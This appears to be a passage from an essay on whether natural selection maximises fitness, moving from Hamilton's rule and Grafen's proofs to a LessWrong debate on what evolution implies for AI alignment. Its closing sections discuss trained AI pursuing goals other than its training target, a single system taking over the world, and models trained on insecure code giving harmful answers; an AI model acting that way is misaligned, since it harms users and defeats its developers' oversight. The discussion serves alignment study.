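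Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 10 per cent more young and each carrier's neighbour 30 per cent fewer, and the relatedness between neighbours is 0.1. In the notation of Hamilton's rule, *C* is −0.1 and *B* is −0.3, so *rB* − *C* is −0.03 + 0.1, or 0.07, and the mutation spreads. By Hamilton's measure, average inclusive fitness rises by 7 per cent as it takes over. But once every individual carries it, each gains 10 per cent from its own behaviour and loses 30 per cent to its neighbour's, so the average number of young falls by 20 per cent. Hamilton's measure leaves out the part of this harm that depends only on how common the mutation has become.

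Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, has tried to establish something different, that individual organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. His project, called Formal Darwinism, connects two pieces of mathematics. One is an equation devised by Price, which in its simplest form is

change in a gene's average frequency = covariance of fitness with the gene ÷ average fitness

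The covariance is positive when individuals with more copies of the gene tend to be fitter. The other piece comes from economics. It consists of a set of available options and a quantity to maximise, and an individual solves the problem if no option in the set would give it more of that quantity. Grafen proved four links between the two:

1. If every individual has the best available traits, selection has no differences to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
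2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection has no differences to act on, but some available alternative would spread if it arose.
3. If individuals differ in the maximised quantity, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with that quantity.
4. If selection has no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread, every individual has the best available traits.

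Grafen first proved the links for organisms that do not affect one another. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the maximised quantity. He has since written that the links support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", except in particular kinds of circumstances.

Birch accepts the proofs but not this interpretation. The sickle-cell population is stable, although its members differ in fitness and better traits are conceivable. If everybody had one copy of the sickle variant, all would have the best available traits, but the population would not stay that way, because a quarter of the next generation would have no copy and a quarter would have two. With the figures used above, average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.7. So the state that Grafen links to the best traits is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable population.

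The links also do not show that selection leads towards the best traits over time. A series of genes could each beat the one before it without bringing the population any closer to an optimum, and the links would hold at every step. Grafen's proofs also assume no mutations, and new adaptations cannot accumulate without them.

Okasha and Paternotte point out that ecologists who rely on fitness maximisation assume that selection has a wide enough range of traits to act on, and that genetics does not stop the best one from spreading. Grafen's links hold whether or not these assumptions are true. If models that assume fitness maximisation predict animal behaviour well, that success is the evidence for using them.

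### The dispute over additivity

Other critics reject inclusive fitness itself, as Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson did in *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013). Calculating an animal's inclusive fitness requires dividing every individual's offspring into portions and crediting each portion to the one animal whose behaviour caused it. The critics object that real effects rarely add up in the way this requires, as Birch explains in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (2019).

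For example, an alarm call may help other animals to escape but reveal the caller's position to the predator. The caller is then less able to benefit when another animal calls. The benefit of a call therefore depends on how both the caller and the listener behave, and no method can correctly credit all of it to one of them. The critics also ask why anyone should accept this difficulty when an animal's own number of offspring predicts changes in gene frequency exactly.

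Defenders usually accept that the effects do not add up exactly. Grafen has written that additivity "is not in general a realistic assumption". They reply that additivity is a good approximation when a mutant differs only slightly from the established type. Suppose a mutant is one percentage point more likely to call. The extra benefit to a listener is then 0.01 times the benefit of a full call. When the listener is also a mutant, the extra interference is 0.01 × 0.01 times the full interference. If a full call's benefit and interference are about equal, the extra interference is a hundred times smaller than the extra benefit and makes almost no difference.

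This defence works only if adaptation happens mainly through small mutations. Fisher argued for this by analogy with a microscope. If a novice turns the focusing knob very slightly, the picture has about an even chance of becoming sharper. A large turn will probably make it worse, even in the right direction, because it may overshoot the best focus. The problem is more severe for a mutation that changes many features at once. Motoo Kimura later objected that small improvements often disappear by chance. H. Allen Orr showed that both were partly right, since the first steps towards an optimum are typically larger than Fisher thought and later ones become smaller.

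Birch agrees with the critics that inclusive fitness is not the best tool for predicting gene frequencies, but he defends it as a standard for judging whether a mutation improves an organism over the long period in which a complex trait evolves. A social behaviour might evolve in three stages. Selection first favours mutations that bring greater benefits to the animal itself, then those that make it help its relatives more, and finally those that reduce the number of offspring it loses by helping. If we measured improvement by the animal's own number of offspring, the second stage would wrongly appear to be a decline. Measuring it by the relatives' offspring would be no better, because the relatives may not benefit from the other two stages. All three stages increase inclusive fitness, provided that each mutation has a small effect.

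A measure that correctly judges each small step need not correspond to any simple quantity that animals maximise overall. In a model that Lehmann and Rousset discuss, an animal gives up its own reproduction with probability *z*, and its neighbour's fertility rises in proportion. The number of young is

(1 − own *z*) × (1 + *a* × neighbour's *z*)

where *a* is the strength of the help. If neighbours have relatedness *r* and each mutation changes *z* slightly, evolution settles where it would if animals were maximising

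(1 − *z*) × (1 + *az*)^*r*

Suppose *a* is 4 and *r* is 1/2, as between full siblings. Then *z* evolves to 1/6, and animals have on average 1.39 times as many young as they would if none gave up reproduction. If every animal gave up reproduction with probability 3/8 instead, the average would be 1.56 times as many. Evolution does maximise the expression with the exponent *r*, but this is neither an animal's own number of young nor the average number in the population. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that picturing individuals as maximisers in such cases is formally correct but not very illuminating.

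Birch also does not claim that inclusive fitness reaches a maximum in nature. Chance, rapid environmental change, interactions between genes and a mutation rate that is too high or too low can prevent improvements from accumulating. He writes that no mathematical proof can show that optimisation of inclusive fitness is common, or even that it ever happens.

### Principles with conditions attached

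Since no maximisation principle holds everywhere, Birch suggests that biologists look for principles that hold under stated conditions. They would start with a trait and ask under what conditions selection reliably produces the best version of it. Those conditions might involve who mates with whom, how social interactions work, how often mutations arise, or how easily mutations can change the trait without disrupting something else.

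Such principles would also help biologists investigate the past. Some traits do seem close to the best available. If selection produces the best available trait only under special conditions, a trait close to it suggests that those conditions once held. Birch treats this as a hypothesis to test, since other histories might produce the same trait.

Metz and colleagues' model of maturity suggests a way to test what selection has maximised. If a species fits the model's other assumptions but first breeds at five years old instead of about two and a half, crowding probably reduced its ancestors' births more than it raised juvenile deaths. Field biologists could then check whether births fall as living populations grow. If juvenile deaths rose instead, either conditions had changed since the trait evolved or selection had not maximised what the biologists thought.

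## A constant criterion or changing targets

If biologists can only say what selection has maximised under special conditions, evolution may never have had a single objective. Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued for this view in 2023. Sotala wrote that selection targets particular traits, such as dark wings in a sooty wood, that the targets change when circumstances do, and that fitness just measures how strongly selection favours each trait at the time. The commenter leogao accepted most of Sotala's biology but replied that reproduction is still the better description of what selection optimises.

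### Breeders and birds

Sotala illustrates his view with a breeder who likes pale moths. He simplifies the genetics to one gene with a pale and a dark variant. Of the breeder's 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group reproduce, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. Each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation.

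| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 | 40% | 32.5% |

The breeder wanted pale moths. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but its fitness measures how strongly the breeder's choices favoured it, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. The calculation would be the same if birds, rather than the breeder, removed the same moths. Sotala concludes that in nature, too, it is more informative to say that selection optimised the moths for colour.

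Leogao replies that causation runs in opposite directions in the two cases. A breeder could pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to leave more offspring. In a wood, chance may determine the state of the trees, but the favoured colour then depends on which moths survive and reproduce best on them.

We can test these descriptions by changing one thing at a time and seeing which colour is favoured by selection. Suppose the breeder keeps moths in cages, while wild moths live in a wood with pale bark.

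| Change | Favoured colour in the cages | Favoured colour in the wood |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pale | Pale |
| Soot darkens the bark | Pale | Dark |
| The breeder comes to prefer dark moths | Dark | Pale |
| Birds start to hunt by smell | Pale | Neither |

In the cages, selection favours pale moths for as long as the breeder likes them, whatever happens to the bark. In the wood, the favoured colour changes with anything that affects which moths birds catch. If selection in sooty woods had favoured darkness itself, dark moths should have kept spreading after the air cleared, but they declined. Sotala can say that the target changed, but to explain when targets change in general, he would have to say that selection favours whichever available trait leaves more surviving copies in present conditions. This is the constant criterion that leogao describes.

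The ranking of traits changes, however, and knowing the criterion is not enough to predict whether moths in a particular wood will be pale or dark. Sotala's description therefore better explains what a particular population became, while leogao's better explains why the ranking changed.

Another participant in the discussion translated one description into the other. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection stops favouring long fur and starts favouring short fur. But it has favoured the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur" all along. A list of such rules covering every possible circumstance would amount to reproducing successfully. No animal could carry such a list, because genes for unused responses decay, and a brain able to work out the right response every time would use too much energy. A constant criterion therefore produces animals with a limited set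 of traits that worked in their ancestors' conditions.

### The comparison with AlphaGo

Leogao compares evolution to the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Early in training, a tactic may work well against weak versions of the program, so training reinforces it. Once other versions learn to defend against it, the tactic stops earning rewards. The favoured tactics change during training, but the goal is always to win.

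Sotala answers that evolution can reverse direction completely. Bacteria may benefit from making a toxin and its antidote, then later benefit from losing both. He compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and later for winning again. He expects such reversals to be common because any trait that uses energy, from venom to the enjoyment of exercise, can be useful in some conditions and wasteful in others.

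But rewarding AlphaGo for losing would change the criterion itself. The equivalent in evolution would be a process that preserved the bacteria with the fewest descendants. In the toxin example, bacteria that leave more descendants spread at every stage, and only the value of the toxin changes. Similarly, a sacrifice that wins one game of Go may lose another.

Sotala's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AlphaGo's rewards consistently pushed it towards winning positions, while evolution never trained a human mind directly on reproduction. Evolution produced a mixture of motives, some tied directly to reproduction, such as wanting surviving children, and others tied to it indirectly, such as wanting to create great art. These motives can compete for a person's time.

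Leogao replies that winning positions in Go look very different depending on the opponent's tactics, just as successful reproduction looks different depending on the dangers an animal faces. If all wins share a feature, such as more territory, so do all cases of reproductive success, such as many offspring. He also doubts that AlphaGo reasons from a general desire to win. He suspects that it has a collection of separate drives suited to different situations, though he expects few people to agree.

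Neither had direct evidence about what happens inside AlphaGo. KataGo's weakness against encircling attacks shows that training with a constant reward can leave large gaps in a program's skill. But a program could have such gaps whether it had one general drive to win or a hundred narrower ones.

The two criteria still reach the learner differently. The result of each game could directly change AlphaGo's network, which then played many more games. A person's brain learns from signals such as pain and praise, but the number of surviving grandchildren comes too late to teach it much. Selection acted on the genes that built the brain and determined which experiences it found rewarding. So even if reproduction was a constant criterion for genes, it reached the brain only through substitutes for reproduction.

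### Counting gene copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell suggests a more definite objective for evolution, something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher on this measure than a typical great ape species. He therefore considers human evolution a case of successful alignment, meaning that the minds it produced served its objective.

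Cannell thinks it hardly matters that few people consciously try to spread their genes, because individuals in any species often fail to reproduce and only the species' total counts. If intelligence had made minds dangerously unreliable at reproduction, he would expect the archaeological record to contain intelligent species, perhaps city-building elephants, that stopped breeding.

The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their total number. Suppose carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A spreads and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result.

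The greedy plants that took their neighbours' water behave like carriers of gene A. A count of gene copies would favour restrained plants, because they leave more offspring when no plant is greedy, but the greedy plants outcompeted them. TekhneMakre grants that the two measures come closer while a species is expanding into empty space, but only until the space is full.

Another commenter pointed out that share of the gene pool can also seem an absurd measure of success. A gene that reduced a species from a million animals to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. This would be a strange definition of what is good for the species, but it is quite a realistic description of what selection can favour, as the bacterial cheaters that destroyed their own populations show.

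Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups. A gene that ruins its species may disappear with it, and genomes contain defences against genes that copy themselves at the expense of other genes. TekhneMakre accepts that species compete but thinks almost all the selection that shaped organisms happened within species. Selection certainly has far more opportunities to act within species than between them. A species that lasts a million years, with a generation every 20 years, goes through 50,000 generations of selection among its members but only one extinction.

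Cannell mainly argues that the details do not matter because humans score highly on any reasonable measure. That is a fair reply to the claim that humanity has been a biological failure so far. But human numbers grew mostly in the last 10,000 years, as people developed farming and other technology. This growth shows what human abilities made possible, but not which criterion governed selection when those abilities evolved. The total number of gene copies, even if precisely defined, is also the wrong quantity for predicting which genes spread.

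### Is the criterion empty?

The breeder example also raises a difficulty for leogao. Pale moths left more copies than dark ones in the cages too, and would have done so whatever the breeder's reasons for preferring them. If anything that spreads counts as fit, the criterion may stay constant only because no result could contradict it.

Philosophers made this charge long before the debate about AI. *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) recounts how Karl Popper and others argued that "survival of the fittest" is circular if the fittest are simply the organisms that leave the most offspring. In a familiar example, lightning kills one of two identical twins before they have children. The surviving twin leaves more offspring, but it would be strange to call that twin fitter, since both had the same traits.

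Susan Mills and John Beatty answered the charge in 1979 with the propensity interpretation of fitness. Robert Brandon had proposed a similar view a year earlier. On this interpretation, an organism's fitness is its tendency to leave offspring in a given environment. The number it actually leaves is evidence of this tendency but also depends on luck. Doulcier and his co-authors compare fitness to the fragility of a vase. A fragile vase may survive a fall that breaks a sturdier one, but it is still the more fragile of the two.

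Under the propensity interpretation, the fitter type can die out, as most new mutations with a small advantage do. If fitness meant actual success, those mutations would count as unfit. The interpretation also allows for births and deaths without selection, as in Yaeger's control runs.

Claims about particular traits can therefore be false. Majerus could have found that black moths survived as well as pale ones in his garden, or better. *Two Faces of Fitness*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2001), calls fitness "both an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor". As a descriptor, it concerns how well an organism copes with its surroundings, and as a predictor, it helps biologists calculate what will happen to a population. Only observation can show whether a particular way of coping, such as matching the bark, leads to more offspring.

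Under the reply, the slogan means that types that tend to leave more offspring will probably leave more offspring, which is still close to true by definition. Some philosophers accept this and say that Darwin's theory never depended on the slogan, because the theory's content lies in claims about which traits exist, how they are inherited and how they affect survival. A scoring rule can also be true by definition. In Go, the player with the higher score wins by definition, but this does not mean that AlphaGo had no objective.

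### One rule without one number

Perhaps no single number measures the tendency to reproduce in every case, which would be a more serious problem for the comparison with a loss function. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin (2004) distinguish Darwin's idea of fitness, which concerns how well an organism's traits suit its way of life, from the reproductive rates that population geneticists use. They doubt that any one measure of reproduction can predict which type will increase for every kind of life history.

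When two types have the same number of offspring per lifetime but breed at different ages, the early breeders gain ground in a growing population and the late breeders gain ground in a shrinking one. Suppose one type breeds at age one and another at age two, and both die after breeding. If each parent leaves two surviving young, the early breeders quadruple in two years while the late breeders only double. If conditions worsen and each parent leaves half an offspring on average, the early breeders fall to a quarter of their number in two years and the late breeders to a half.

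Even for one type in one environment, an average can hide important differences. Doulcier and colleagues give the example of a loaded die that lands only on one or six and has the same average score as a fair die, 3.5, though the two are not equivalent. Similarly, a plant that always leaves two offspring may have the same average as one that leaves either none or four, but their lineages may have different chances of surviving.

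Averaging over environments can also give misleading predictions. Doulcier and colleagues illustrate this with a game based on peppered moths. A player representing one colour of moth scores a point whenever a coin lands heads. There are two coins, one for each colour of bark, and a die determines which one the player tosses. Suppose one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If the player throws the die before every toss, the long-run average is 0.5 points per toss. If the player throws it only once, at the start, the long-run average is either 0.9 or 0.1, so 0.5 does not predict the result of any single game. Similarly, an average over pale and dark woods does not predict which moths will spread in a wood that has darkened permanently.

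If woods darken and clear many times, the average becomes accurate again over a long enough period. But in that time, mutation will make some descendants of pale moths dark and some descendants of dark moths pale. Eventually, the two founders have the same expected growth rate, so the measure no longer distinguishes them. Doulcier and colleagues conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict evolution. They recommend methods such as those behind invasion fitness, which calculate a type's prospects in a specified environment.

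The constant part of selection is therefore a comparison between the types present, over some period and in some environment. This criterion can stay the same even though no quantity has to rise over time and a biologist may need a different measure for each case. This supports leogao against the view that selection is just a series of unrelated targets. But it also supports Sotala's complaint that selection does not optimise for fitness the way engineers might optimise an image classifier, where one fixed formula scores every answer.

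### What the argument about AI needs

The argument from evolution draws one conclusion about abilities and another about motives, and the two depend on different senses of "narrow". The conclusion about abilities is that training on a narrow objective can produce a broadly capable system. For evolution to support this, its objective must have had a simple criterion and must also have involved a limited range of situations or limited demands on ability, as chess does.

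If reproduction was simple to state but broad in its demands, the argument about abilities is much weaker. It would show only that a simple criterion can produce broad abilities in a demanding environment, which Silver and colleagues already expect. This may be relevant to language models, because predicting the next word is a simple criterion applied to texts on almost every subject.

The conclusion about motives requires only that a process can consistently favour one result while producing minds that want something else, whether or not the situations and demands are limited. A demanding environment may even make this more likely, because animals need many working drives long before they can understand reproduction. Leogao says that the argument depends on motives such as curiosity and fear of death, not on a single training goal or an unchanging environment. These motives can lead to very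 different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, people have always hated disease, but that motive led them to eradicate smallpox only recently.

If only trait rankings exist, humans have no single objective to depart from, which changes the argument about motives. Sotala thinks people mostly still want what selection favoured wanting, including sex, having children and protecting them. He does not see contraception as a sudden break, since foragers already limited their families, often through infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In his view, training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about children than like optimising them for genetic fitness. An AI's values might therefore last even better than ours, since its developers could keep the target constant.

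This is reassuring only if the trait that training produces is what the developers wanted. Selection favoured a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. A person who puts sucralose in their coffee is still doing what selection favoured if the target was the taste, but not if it was the energy. Developers usually care about a trait's effects, but training can reward only behaviour that occurs in training, and a trait with good effects there may have bad ones elsewhere. This problem can arise separately for every trait, so denying that evolution had a single objective does not remove it.

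In *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre reformulates the argument without giving evolution a goal. TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no preferences about the long-term future. A program that searches for faster chip layouts has none either, yet it optimises very effectively. In this version, "selection-misalignment" occurs when a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that plans for another. The criterion must stay constant for at least long enough to shape the agent.

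How badly the agent's plans will diverge is a separate question. Sotala agrees that behaviour can continue after it stops having the effects that made selection favour it. But he rejects the stronger claim that human history shows an AI's behaviour will, by default, diverge from its training goal beyond recognition. Leogao thinks the weaker claim is enough to make the danger serious. Soares, who posts as So8res, also separates two claims. The first is that humans trade genetic fitness against other values. The second, which is more controversial, is that if an AI valued goodness in the same partial way, the future it shaped would not be particularly good.

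Evolution is only one case, and its learning process was very different from those used in AI. A commenter on Cannell's post argues that evolution can show that a trained system need not pursue what its training rewarded, but that estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure requires details of the specific learning algorithm. Cannell draws an optimistic lesson mainly for a world with many AI systems, whose separate errors might partly cancel out. He accepts that the comparison with a successful species no longer holds if one system suddenly takes over the world.

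Researchers can also test the effects of narrow training directly in AI models. In work published in 2025 and 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.
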